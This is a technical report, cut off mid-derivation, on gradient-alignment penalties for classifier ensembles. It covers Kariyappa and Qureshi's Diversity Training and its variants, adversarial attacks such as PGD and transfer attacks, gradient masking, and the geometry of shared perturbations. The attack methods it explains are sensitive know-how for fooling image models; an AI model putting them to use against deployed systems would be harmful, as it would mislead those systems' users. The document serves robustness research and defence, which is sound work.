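# Gradient-alignment penalties for model ensembles: how they work, how they reached routing and reinforcement learning, and whether they improve worst-case robustness

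## Why might several models be harder to fool than one?

A gradient-alignment penalty is an extra term in the training of an ensemble, a group of models that jointly produce one output. The penalty grows when the models' input gradients point the same way. An input gradient is the derivative of a model's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is, with respect to the input rather than the model's weights. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) proposed the penalty for image classifiers in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, hoping it would make a small malicious change to an image less likely to fool several models at once. Researchers have since applied the idea to neural networks that plan delivery routes, and a nearly identical penalty appears in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to make decisions from recorded data.

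### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the classifier. The altered image $x'$ is adversarial if

$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq y.$$

$\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit, and the double bars measure the size of the change. Researchers mostly use two norms for this. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

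Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, is 8/255, which lets an attacker shift all 3,072 values in a picture by up to 8 each. A red value of 120, for example, could become anything from 112 to 128. The usual L2 limit on the same dataset is 0.5, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Spread evenly, a change of that size moves each value by only about 2.3 steps out of 255, but an attacker can also concentrate it in a few pixels. Bunzel (2026) treats the L2 limit as the weaker threat in *VanillaBench*, a comparison of 186 defended image models.

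### Why the gradient gives the attack its direction

Small changes to an input can shift a model's score substantially because their effects add up across many input values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the input values. If the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. This shift can be large even when $\epsilon$ is small, because $n$ can run to thousands. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. With weights of equal size and 3,072 values, the aligned change shifts the score about 55 times as much as random noise typically does.

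Neural networks are not linear, but over a short distance the input gradient does the job of the weights. For each pixel value it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method takes one full-sized step accordingly:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one such step with $\epsilon = 0.25$ made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassify 89.4% of the images.

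The linear picture is only approximate. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption that the loss is a straight slope around the image. A gradient computed at the starting point can therefore go stale on the way, and it pays to take smaller steps and look again. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack:

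$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

In each round, the attacker computes the gradient at the current point $x^t$ and moves every value by a small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the result to the permitted region. Under the L-infinity norm, the projection clips each value, so one that began at 120 and has reached 130 goes back to 128. Under the L2 norm, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens the total change to $\epsilon$ if it exceeds that length. Repeating the step strengthens the attack. On one CIFAR-10 network, a single step left 56.1% of the test images correctly classified, and twenty smaller steps left 45.8%.

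Those percentages are robust accuracies. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. What a defender would really like to know is worst-case robustness, the share that survives every permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big]\Big].$$

Nobody can try every $\delta$, so any one attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack often gives one that is far too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack and ran it on over 50 published models. They measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one model, and more than 10% lower for 13 of them.

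### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the target's architecture and weights and can compute its true input gradient. A transfer attacker lacks the weights and instead trains a substitute, often on the same data, attacks it with full access, and submits the result to the target. This works because networks with different architectures or training sets often misclassify the same altered inputs, but it is weaker than a direct attack. Seven steps of projected gradient descent cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from 87.3% to 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients. Accuracy fell only to 64.2% with gradients from an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% with gradients from a copy trained only on unaltered images.

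So a defence can stop transfer attacks just by making the target's gradients unlike the substitute's. The target may still have as many weak directions as before, and an attacker who can compute its gradients will find them.

A standard attack may suit a defence badly, so giving the attacker full access is still not the hardest test. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, for example by choosing a different loss to maximise or by targeting the component that the defence depends on. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences this way and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. Almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but those attacks were not strong enough.

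### Gradient masking

When a defence passes a test it should fail, a common reason is gradient masking. The local gradient no longer leads toward the nearest adversarial examples, although they still exist within the perturbation limit.

Croce and Hein describe a simple way this can happen. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Multiplying every logit by a thousand doesn't change which is highest, so the classifier makes the same decisions. But it pushes the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, and the model looks robust. When Croce and Hein divided the logits of one published CIFAR-10 model by a constant, the same attack started working.

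Randomness in the model can have a similar effect, and so can any operation that has no derivative. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one year of the machine-learning conference ICLR and found that seven relied on masking. They replaced the operations that had no derivative with smooth approximations, averaged gradients over the randomness, and broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. They also listed warning signs. For instance, if a transfer attack does better than a white-box one, something is wrong with the white-box attack, because it has more information and should do at least as well. But a defence can show none of the signs and still mask its gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

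### Adversarial training, the usual comparison

One of the two defences in that group that did not rely on masking was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against its own current weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

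The inner maximization is an attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the examples the attack finds. Mądry and colleagues ran seven PGD steps on each batch of CIFAR-10 images before updating the weights, so the method takes a lot of computation.

It also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Across the 98 models that Bunzel compares on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this accuracy averages 7.59 percentage points below that of an undefended network of the same or a similar design. The most robust of the 98 classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Any other defence has to be compared with results like these under white-box attack.

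### How an ensemble combines its members

An attacker who faces several models must defeat whatever rule turns their outputs into one.

| Rule | The ensemble's output | What the attacker must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The class with the highest mean score | Shift the mean, which one badly fooled member may be enough to do |
| Majority vote | The class that most members choose | Fool at least two members out of three, or three out of five |
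| Best result | The best of the members' candidate answers | Make every member do badly on the same input |
| Lowest value | The smallest of the members' estimates | Raise every member's estimate, or lower just one |

A route planner can use the best-result rule by running every member of the ensemble and keeping the shortest route, since route length is easy to measure. A classifier cannot use this rule because the correct label is unknown when it makes its decision. The lowest-value rule is used in reinforcement learning, where critics (networks that estimate the future reward of an action) tend to overestimate. It protects against inflated estimates but leaves the ensemble more exposed to deflated ones. In both routing and reinforcement learning, the system follows a policy, a rule that selects its next action given the current situation.

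A classifier ensemble can average its members' outputs or take a vote, and the choice can greatly affect robustness. In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) summed the logits of three CIFAR-10 networks, each trained with a different variant of adversarial training. The ensemble had 51.9% robust accuracy, less than its best member had alone (54.86%). On the same attacked images, two members were still right about two-thirds of the time, but the third was right only 48.8% of the time, and its large wrong scores pulled the sum toward the wrong class. With a majority vote, the same three networks reached 57.4%. Most of voting's advantage disappeared when the members were nearly equal in robustness, with the best voting ensemble at 59.17% and the best summed ensemble at 57.9%.

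The voting figures need some caution. A vote is a discrete count and has no gradient, so Devvrit and colleagues had to invent attacks for it, such as repeatedly pushing whichever correct member is least confident, and a better attack could lower the figures. Averaging probabilities instead of logits, which *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes as an option, limits each member's influence, because with three equal members each can move the mean by at most a third. But it applies a softmax to each member's logits before averaging, and a saturated softmax can mask gradients, as noted above. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) reports extra attacks on the raw logits for this reason.

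A more elaborate rule can hide even more. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a classifier that treats several layers of one network as members and, after some rescaling, keeps the third-highest score for each class. AutoAttack left it at 62% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues swapped the rule for a plain mean, computed their attack on that version, averaged over the model's randomness, and carried the result back to the original. Robust accuracy fell to 11%. (These are corrected figures; a bug in their first version had allowed perturbations larger than the limit.)

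### The hope behind diversity

Training more networks does not help much on its own. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations aimed at the whole ensemble caused an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations aimed at a single member caused one of 87.9%. The networks had learned much the same function, so they had similar weaknesses.

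Kariyappa and Qureshi represent the perturbations that fool each member as a circle in a Venn diagram. In this picture, an attack on the ensemble must fall where the circles overlap, so training that reduces the overlap leaves less room for an attack, even if no circle shrinks. The picture fits a vote or a best-result rule well, but a sum of logits less well, since Devvrit and colleagues' ensemble misclassified many images that two of its three members classified correctly.

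Some recent evidence supports the premise that models can share weaknesses to different degrees. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many distinct perturbations it takes to fool a given fraction of a pool of separate models. Pools of MNIST classifiers with varied architectures and training took more perturbations to fool than pools that varied only in their random starting weights. When the researchers fine-tuned 20 of the varied models on labels from one shared teacher network, the number needed to fool 85% of them dropped substantially. Each model on its own was about as easy to attack as before, so testing models one at a time would have missed the change. Attacking a pool differs from attacking an ensemble, though, because each perturbation may fool a different model in the pool, whereas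 a single input must fool the ensemble.

Diversity may also conflict with the strength of the individual members. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes ensembles in which the researchers limited how sharply each member's output could change with its input. Every member became more robust, but the members also became more alike and attacks transferred between them more often, which weakened the ensemble. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly reports that separate defences with similar training goals can have overlapping remaining weaknesses. Kariyappa and Qureshi acted on the gradients directly, and claimed protection only against transfer attacks.

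## How does the gradient-alignment penalty work, and what did its first test show?

Kariyappa and Qureshi wanted to shrink the set of perturbations that fool several ensemble members at once. To train for that, they needed a differentiable measure of the set's size. Existing methods for estimating how many independent directions lead to adversarial examples either required heavy computation or were not differentiable, so Kariyappa and Qureshi used the angle between the members' input gradients as a proxy.

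### From two gradients to one penalty

Let $J_a$ be the loss of member $a$ on an image $x$. The cosine similarity of two members' input gradients is

$$CS(a,b) = \frac{\langle \nabla_x J_a,\ \nabla_x J_b\rangle}{\|\nabla_x J_a\|\,\|\nabla_x J_b\|}.$$

The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For a model with two input values, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0.

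If an attacker takes a short step of length $\epsilon$ along member $a$'s gradient, $a$'s loss rises by $\epsilon\|\nabla_x J_a\|$ and member $b$'s loss changes by $\epsilon\|\nabla_x J_b\|\,CS(a,b)$, as long as both losses are approximately linear over that step. When the cosine similarity $CS(a,b)$ is 0.9, $b$'s loss rises nine-tenths as fast as it would if the attacker had followed $b$'s own gradient. At 0.1 it rises a tenth as fast, and at −0.2 it falls slightly.

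An ensemble of $N$ members has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so there are many cosines to reduce. Kariyappa and Qureshi first summarised them by their coherence, which is the largest cosine of any pair:

$$\text{coherence} = \max_{a \neq b}\ CS(a,b).$$

Coherence is awkward to minimise. Only the most aligned pair affects it, so each training step acts on that pair alone, and the pressure jumps to another pair as soon as the order changes. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore replaced the maximum with a smooth approximation, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and called the result the Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL):

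$$\text{GAL} = \log \sum_{1 \le a < b \le N} \exp\big(CS(a,b)\big).$$

If three members have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2, their coherence is 0.9. The exponentials of the cosines are 2.46, 1.11 and 0.82, which add up to about 4.38, and GAL is the logarithm of that sum, about 1.48. The derivative of GAL with respect to each cosine is that pair's exponential divided by the sum, so the most aligned pair receives about 56% of the training pressure, the second 25% and the third 19%. Penalizing coherence instead would put all the pressure on the first pair.

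The approximation is loose because cosines only range from −1 to 1, so the most aligned pair gets at most about 7.4 times the weight of the least aligned. In a five-member ensemble with one pair fully aligned and the other nine at right angles, the aligned pair gets 23% of the weight, compared with 10% under a plain average. GAL therefore behaves more like an average weighted toward the most aligned pairs than like a maximum.

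The full training loss adds GAL to the members' ordinary classification loss:

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \lambda\,\text{GAL}.$$

Kariyappa and Qureshi called training with this loss Diversity Training (DivTrain). A larger $\lambda$ makes the ensemble more robust but less accurate on ordinary images, and they set it to 0.5 after finding by trial that this gave a good balance. If every cosine drops from 1 to 0, GAL falls by exactly 1 and the loss by 0.5, however many members the ensemble has. The members have to train together because each cosine depends on the weights of two members.

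Because GAL divides by the lengths of the gradients, it depends only on their directions. It therefore doesn't limit how steeply any member's loss rises, and a member can remain as easy to fool on its own as before.

### Training through a gradient

Ordinary training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights. GAL is computed from input gradients, which are already derivatives, so updating the weights requires second derivatives, which measure how each input gradient changes as each weight changes. The standard technique is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) describes it as two passes of automatic differentiation. The first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the second runs back through that computation to find how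 the penalty depends on the weights.

A full table of these second derivatives would have about three billion entries for a CIFAR-10 network with a million weights. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains why this table is unnecessary. The software records the operations in the first backward pass, reduces the resulting gradient to a single number, and differentiates that number.

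The extra pass still adds computation. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, counted the linear operations in a training step, which usually take up most of the time. A network with $L$ layers needs $2L-1$ of them without a penalty and $4L-1$ with a penalty on the input gradient of its own loss. For 20 layers, the count rises from 39 to 79, so the work roughly doubles. Comparing more pairs adds little work, since each member's gradient can be reused in every cosine that involves it. Five members need five input gradients, and the ten cosines are then simple products.

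Kariyappa and Qureshi report no training times. Finlay and Oberman's measurements give a rough idea of the time involved, although their penalty acts on the length of one network's gradient rather than on the angle between two networks' gradients. They compared the loss at two nearby points instead of using double backpropagation, and this was about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Training took about 5.2 hours with their penalty, 2.1 hours without any defence, and 12.1 hours with seven-step adversarial training at a limit of 8/255.

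### Sparse gradients and noisy images

Most image networks of the time used the ReLU activation function, which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Etmann shows that a penalty on the input gradient can still train these networks' weights, even though ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1 and its second derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere. As long as no unit switches on or off, a ReLU network's raw output is linear in the input, and the slope of that output is a product of the layers' weights, so changing the weights changes the slope. The penalty jumps whenever a unit switches, but averaging over a batch of images smooths the jumps.

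Kariyappa and Qureshi were worried about a different problem, which was that inactive ReLU units send back a gradient of zero and so left many zeros in the input gradients. The cosine's numerator multiplies the two gradients value by value and adds up the products. Where both values are zero, a small change to either one leaves the product at zero, so the penalty has no effect there. They say this stopped the networks from training. They switched to Leaky ReLU, whose small slope for negative values lets every unit pass some gradient back. They give no figures for the ReLU version, so it is hard to tell how severe the problem was.

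GAL lowers the cosines only at the points where training computes them, but an attacker moves to other points nearby. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore also added noisy copies of the training images to cover the area around each one. They drew the noise from a truncated normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.045 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on MNIST.

The noise makes the results harder to interpret. Kariyappa and Qureshi mention the noisy copies only for the diverse ensembles, and describe the baseline as an ensemble trained with the ordinary loss. Noise can act as a defence by itself. Finlay and Oberman cite Bishop's (1995) result that training with Gaussian noise is equivalent to penalising the squared length of the input gradient. If the baseline had no noisy copies, the noise may account for some of the improvement that Kariyappa and Qureshi attributed to GAL.

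### The first experiment

Kariyappa and Qureshi trained five-member target ensembles on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each target, they trained a separate five-member substitute with the same architectures and data. They then computed transfer attacks on the substitute by raising its members' average loss.

The test used five attacks. Two took a single step, one of them from a random starting point. The third took ten smaller steps, and the fourth took ten steps while keeping a running average of past gradients. The fifth was a 30-step version of projected gradient descent with a different loss. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity limits were 0.03, which is close to the usual 8/255, and 0.09, which is about 23/255, on a scale from 0 to 1.

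For comparison, Kariyappa and Qureshi tried ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues had proposed in 2017. It adds adversarial examples to the training data, but computes them against a fixed network trained beforehand, so it needs no new attack at every update. They computed these examples with a single-step attack on a network of the same architecture. The method therefore trained the target on examples quite similar to the transfer attacks it would face.

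The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that ensembles of Conv-4, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. The last two columns give the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks.

| Training | Ordinary images | Iterated attack, 0.03 | Iterated attack, 0.09 | Lowest of five, 0.03 | Lowest of five, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1 | 9.5 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
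| DivTrain | 82.4 | 51.4 | 5.6 | 35.0 | 5.6 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 82.9 | 69.4 | 54.3 | 59.9 | 38.6 |
| Both | 80.5 | 72.4 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 54.2 |

At the smaller limit, DivTrain raised accuracy under the iterated attack from 9.5% to 51.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2.7 points. At the larger limit, it raised accuracy under the attack only from 2.8% to 5.6%. Ensemble adversarial training did much better at both limits and reduced accuracy on ordinary images slightly less.

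DivTrain looks more useful as an addition to ensemble adversarial training. Combining them raised the lowest Conv-4 accuracy by 7 points at the smaller limit and by 15.6 at the larger one. The gains were 5.4 and 15.8 points with ResNet-20, a deeper network, and 2.3 and 11.8 points with an ensemble of mixed architectures.

The plain DivTrain results also depend heavily on the attack. At the larger limit, the ResNet-20 ensemble kept 44.2% accuracy under the iterated attack but only 11.7% under the version with a running average. The lowest figure is an upper bound on accuracy against all five attacks combined, because one attack may succeed on images where another fails. Kariyappa and Qureshi do not report how many images the ensembles classified correctly under all five. They also do not specify whether the ensembles averaged their members' outputs or took a vote.

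**Kariyappa and Qureshi computed every attack on a substitute, so they tested no white-box attacks on the target ensembles.** They left attacks computed on diverse ensembles to future work, so the substitutes seem to have been ordinary ensembles. An attacker who trained a substitute with DivTrain might have matched the target's gradients more closely and done better, even without the target's weights.

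To check the mechanism, Kariyappa and Qureshi also plotted the coherence of each ensemble's gradients across images and found that it was lower after DivTrain, as intended. They then counted adversarial directions around images for the Conv-4 ensembles, using sets of 4 to 64 perturbations at right angles to one another, each partly aligned with the sign of the loss gradient. In a set of four, each perturbation matches the gradient's sign on 75% of the input values, and in a set of 64, on about 56%. Fewer of these perturbations fooled the ensemble trained with DivTrain. This supports the claim that DivTrain removes some adversarial directions, but the perturbations are fixed single steps, and an attacker who recomputes the gradient between steps can find other directions.

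A later test of DivTrain against transfer attacks found much smaller gains. In *PARL*, Alam, Datta and colleagues (2021) used their own implementation to train ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. At a limit of 0.07, DivTrain raised accuracy over an ordinary ensemble from 7.5% to 9.3% under an iterated attack and from 1.6% to 7.6% under projected gradient descent. Kariyappa and Qureshi had reported 44.2% for the same type of network under an iterated attack with a larger limit. Several differences could explain the gap. Alam and colleagues used three members instead of five, took a majority vote, and ran their attack for 50 steps instead of ten. They also describe augmenting the images with shifts, flips and crops but mention no noisy copies. The reason for the gap is unclear because these differences were not varied separately.

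### Three variants

*Learning from Peers* (2025) groups GAL with methods that diversify the ensemble members' scores for the wrong classes or the features they learn, and with TRS, which also makes the members smoother. After 2019, researchers often combined diversity with adversarial training, as *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* recounts. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning trained critics with a penalty nearly identical to GAL's.

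Three variants for image classifiers closely resemble GAL. Adam and Speciel (2020) proposed the gradient diversity rating in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*. Alam and colleagues introduced the pairwise adversarially robust loss (PARL). Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) presented the negative correlation ensemble in *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble*.

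| Method | Quantity differentiated with respect to the input | How the members' gradients enter | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL (Kariyappa and Qureshi) | Each member's loss | Log-sum-exp of the cosines of all pairs | Higher accuracy under transfer attacks |
| Gradient diversity rating (Adam and Speciel) | Each member's confidence in the correct class | Share of directions that lower every member's confidence | Lower ratings go with fewer attacks that fool every member |
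| PARL (Alam and colleagues) | Outputs of the hidden layers | Sum of cosines over layers and pairs | Higher accuracy under transfer attacks than earlier ensemble defences |
| Negative correlation ensemble (Luo and colleagues) | Each member's loss | Comparison of each gradient with the ensemble's average, in direction and length | Higher accuracy under white-box attacks |

#### Gradient diversity rating

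For any image, some directions of change lower every member's confidence in the correct class at once. Adam and Speciel measured the share of all directions that do this and averaged it over a test set. The share is 50% for a single network, and also for any number of identical copies. For two members it is

$$R = \frac{\pi - \arccos CS(1,2)}{2\pi},$$

which gives 50%, 25% and 0% at cosines of 1, 0 and −1. If $N$ members have gradients at right angles, the share is $1/2^N$. The three members with cosines of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2 would score about 21%, compared with 12.5% for three gradients at right angles.

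Adam and Speciel had two objections to GAL for larger ensembles. First, minimising it pushes the gradients toward an arrangement in which every pair has the same angle between them, which they considered an unnecessary constraint on training. Second, the cosine of that angle is −0.25 with five members and approaches 0 as the ensemble grows. They expected separately trained networks to have roughly perpendicular gradients anyway, so the penalty would add nothing.

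That expectation is doubtful. Kariyappa and Qureshi measured higher coherence in ordinary ensembles than in diverse ones. Alam and colleagues also give an example in which two networks that differed only in their random starting weights had gradients pointing in almost the same direction on an image of a frog.

Adam and Speciel acknowledge that the rating has limits. Three copies of one adversarially trained network would score 50%, yet they might well withstand attacks better than three ordinary networks scoring 12.5%. An ensemble in which each member always gives a different fixed answer would score a perfect 0% but be useless. The rating also has no direct formula for five or more members. The best option then is to estimate the share by sampling random directions, which is unlikely to be practical during training.

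Their experiment used three-member ensembles on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and included white-box attacks. Ensembles with lower ratings tended to be harder to attack. But an attack counted as successful only if all three members gave the same wrong answer, even though fooling two would defeat a majority vote. Projected gradient descent often succeeded at larger limits whether or not training included a gradient term, and Adam and Speciel ran it on only 500 images.

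#### Pairwise adversarially robust loss

Alam and colleagues reasoned that the input gradient depends on all of a network's layers, so they tried to make the layers differ between ensemble members. For each hidden layer, they summed the layer's outputs and took the gradient of the sum with respect to the input. They then computed the cosine between each pair of members' gradients at that layer, and summed the cosines over all layers and pairs. They did not use a log-sum-exp, so nearly aligned pairs receive no extra weight. However, an attacker follows the gradient of the loss, which can still be similar across members whose early-layer gradients differ.

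Alam and colleagues applied the penalty to the first seven convolutional layers. In the same transfer test at a limit of 0.07, accuracy was 20.8% under the iterated attack and 15.7% under projected gradient descent, roughly twice what their version of DivTrain achieved. Accuracy on ordinary images was almost the same, at 91.1% and 91.2%. Applying the penalty to only three layers raised accuracy on ordinary images to 92.5% but substantially reduced robustness to transfer attacks. They also tested white-box attacks, described the method's robustness to them as "still quite low", and suggested adding adversarial training.

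#### Negative correlation ensemble

Luo and colleagues compared each member's gradient with the average gradient of the whole ensemble, $\bar\nabla$. Their direction penalty for member $i$ is

$$CS(\nabla_x J_i, \bar\nabla)\sum_{j\neq i} CS(\nabla_x J_j, \bar\nabla).$$

The penalty turns member $i$ away from the average if the other members mostly align with it, and toward the average if they mostly point against it.

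A second penalty deals with the lengths that GAL leaves out. Luo and colleagues were concerned that a white-box attacker could defeat the ensemble through a few members with large gradients. For each member, the penalty multiplies its gradient length's deviation from the average $g$ by the sum of the other members' deviations, and divides by $g^2$. Deviations from an average always add up to zero, so the penalty simplifies to

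$$-\frac{(\|\nabla_x J_i\| - g)^2}{g^2}.$$

Lowering it makes the members' gradients differ more in length on any given image, although Luo and colleagues say they aim to balance the lengths. They argue that no member can easily keep a small gradient on every image, so different members should have the large gradients on different images.

They trained on noisy copies like those of Kariyappa and Qureshi and compared several ensembles under white-box attack. Under an iterated attack that keeps a running average of gradients, with a perturbation limit of 0.03, the ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-20 models classified 20.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The negative correlation ensemble classified 30.0% correctly, and the GAL ensemble 1.3%. If the ordinary ensemble also trained on the noisy copies, as the set-up description suggests, GAL made the ensemble much easier to attack directly.

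The attack settings and some of the other results suggest that the attacks were unreliable. Projected gradient descent is meant to take small steps, but Luo and colleagues used steps as large as the whole perturbation limit, so a better-tuned attack might lower the accuracy of every ensemble. One GAL ensemble on Fashion-MNIST classified only 67.2% of ordinary images correctly but 92.8% of images altered by a single-step attack. An attack that raises accuracy by 25 points is following a misleading gradient, a typical symptom of gradient masking.

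## When do differently directed gradients stop a shared attack?

DivTrain lowers the cosines between the members' input gradients. This helps only if it leaves an attacker no single direction that works well against every member. For very small perturbations, each member's loss is approximately linear, so geometry alone determines how much protection a given cosine provides.

### What one perturbation can do to every member

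The general formula below was derived for this report. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) prove the two-member case as a step toward the theorem in *TRS*.

Suppose $N$ members have input gradients $g_1, \dots, g_N$ of length 1, and every pair of gradients has the same cosine $c$. The attacker chooses a perturbation $\delta$ with L2 length at most $\epsilon$ to maximize the smallest loss increase among the members. Under the linear approximation, member $i$'s loss rises by $g_i \cdot \delta$.

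The smallest rise cannot exceed the average rise. If $s$ is the sum of the gradients, the average is $s \cdot \delta / N$, which is largest when $\delta$ points along $s$ and then equals $\epsilon\|s\|/N$. Multiplying out the sum gives $\|s\|^2 = N + N(N-1)c$. A step along $s$ also raises every member's loss equally, because each gradient makes the same angle with $s$. The attacker can therefore reach the limit:

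$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon}\ \min_i\ g_i \cdot \delta \;=\; \epsilon\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}}.$$

An attack on a single member raises its loss by $\epsilon$, so the square root is the fraction of that increase that one perturbation can cause in all the members at once.

| Cosine of every pair | Two members | Three members | Five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 82% | 77% |
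| 0 | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| −0.25 | 61% | 41% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 50% | 0% | impossible |
| −1 | 0% | impossible | impossible |

When the members' gradients are all at right angles, a shared attack still has 58% of its single-model effect with three members and 45% with five. An attacker can restore the full effect against $N$ members by making the perturbation $\sqrt{N}$ times as long, which is 1.73 times for three members and 2.24 times for five. Cutting the shared effect to a tenth would take 100 members, all with gradients at right angles to each other.

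The squared length $N + N(N-1)c$ cannot be negative, so the common cosine $c$ can be no lower than $-1/(N-1)$, which makes some entries impossible. At that limit the gradients cancel out, and no small perturbation raises every member's loss. Two members can reach the ideal of −1 by having exactly opposite gradients, but a third gradient cannot be opposite to both. Three members can get no lower than −0.5, and five no lower than −0.25.

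Against a majority vote of three members whose gradients are at right angles, the attacker keeps 71% of the single-model effect, because fooling two members is enough. Even at the lowest possible cosine, they keep 50% when they must fool two members out of three and 41% when they must fool three out of five. Averaging does not remove the problem either, because a step along $s$ is also the best way to raise the members' mean loss, and it raises the mean by the amount in the table.

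In practice, gradient cosines differ between pairs of members. In the earlier example, three members have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2. The perturbation that most increases their mean loss raises it by 71% of the single-model effect, but raises the least affected member's loss by only 42% of that effect. A different perturbation raises every member's loss by at least 63% of it.

Under an L-infinity limit, orthogonality may provide no protection. Suppose one member looks only at the left half of an image and another only at the right half. Their gradients are orthogonal because the two halves share no pixels. But the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so an attacker can combine the strongest attack on each half in the same image, and each member is affected as much as if it had been attacked alone.

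### Gradients turn as the input moves

The formula holds only while the gradients stay roughly constant, and an attacker isn't confined to that distance. Consider two losses that depend on a single input value $x$:

$$J_1 = x + \tfrac{1}{50}\sin(100x), \qquad J_2 = x - \tfrac{1}{50}\sin(100x).$$

At $x = 0$ their slopes are 3 and −1, so the gradients point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1, the best possible value under the penalty. Yet the two losses never differ by more than 0.04, and if the attacker raises $x$ by 0.5, both rise by about 0.5. The slopes have opposite signs only because of a small, rapid oscillation around a shared trend, and after a step of about 0.01 they have the same sign.

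A network trained to lower the cosine at its training images could learn such ripples and satisfy the penalty while keeping the weakness it shares with the other members. Kariyappa and Qureshi's noisy copies apply the penalty at more points, but in 3,072 dimensions random noise rarely moves an image far in the direction an attacker would choose. Yang and colleagues plotted how a GAL ensemble classified points around test images and found very irregular boundaries between classes. They also point out that two classifiers' decision boundaries can lie arbitrarily close together while their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere.

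### A bound that needs smoothness as well

Yang and colleagues rule out such ripples by limiting how fast the gradients can change. They call a model $\beta$-smooth if, for any two inputs and any label, the difference between its loss gradients is at most $\beta$ times the distance between the inputs. A linear loss has $\beta = 0$. In the ripple example, $\beta$ is 200.

Their theorem concerns a targeted attack, which tries to make models $F$ and $G$ both give the same wrong label $y_t$. It bounds the probability that both models classify an image correctly before the attack and both output $y_t$ after it:

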